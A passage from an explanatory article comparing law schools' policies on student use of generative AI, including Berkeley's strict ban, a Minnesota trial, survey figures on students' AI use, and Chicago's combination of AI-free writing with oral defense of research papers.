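| Columbia | No generative AI, even if the student documents it | No generative AI | Not covered by this policy |
| Chicago | AI for brainstorming and proofreading, plus an oral discussion of major research papers | No AI | First-year students write without AI and also practice with it |
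| Texas | Instructors decide, and some ask students to document their use | Almost no take-home exams | AI goals in required courses, and licenses for legal AI tools |

Berkeley's unusually detailed policy bans AI for planning, outlining, drafting, revising, translating and editing work for credit, and even for correcting grammar, according to ABA Journal's *UC Berkeley Law School restricts use of AI by students*. Chris Hoofnagle, the professor who proposed the policy, had seen questionable legal reasoning in a growing number of assignments. Semafor's *UC Berkeley bans AI use for law students* reports that students may still use AI outside assignments, for example as a tutor.

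The Minnesota trial offers some support for Berkeley's caution about AI editing, at least for strong writers, but gives little reason to stop experienced students from using AI to summarize sources that they then check. No first-year students took part, so the trial doesn't show what they should do. Schwarcz himself is wary of letting them use AI too early, since they can't yet judge its answers.

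Strict bans have a drawback, because students will encounter these tools at work. In one survey that Hicks cites, 96 percent of summer associates, who are mostly law students working at firms, said they used AI there. In a survey of 1,874 law students reported in ABA Journal's *Students say law school isn't prepping them to use AI in practice*, only 30 percent of third-year students thought their school was preparing them to use AI in practice. A future clerk needs to be able to read a judgment without AI and to know how the tools go wrong.

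The University of Chicago Law School is trying to teach both. In the 2026–27 academic year, it is banning laptops and phones from required first-year classes, with some exceptions, and holding those exams without internet access or electronic files. In the research and writing course, students write without AI but also use it for research and revision, and instructors review their writing and their use of AI. Students who write a major research paper will also have to answer questions about it in person. A student who let AI do the thinking may still produce an acceptable paper, but will find it harder to defend the reasoning aloud.
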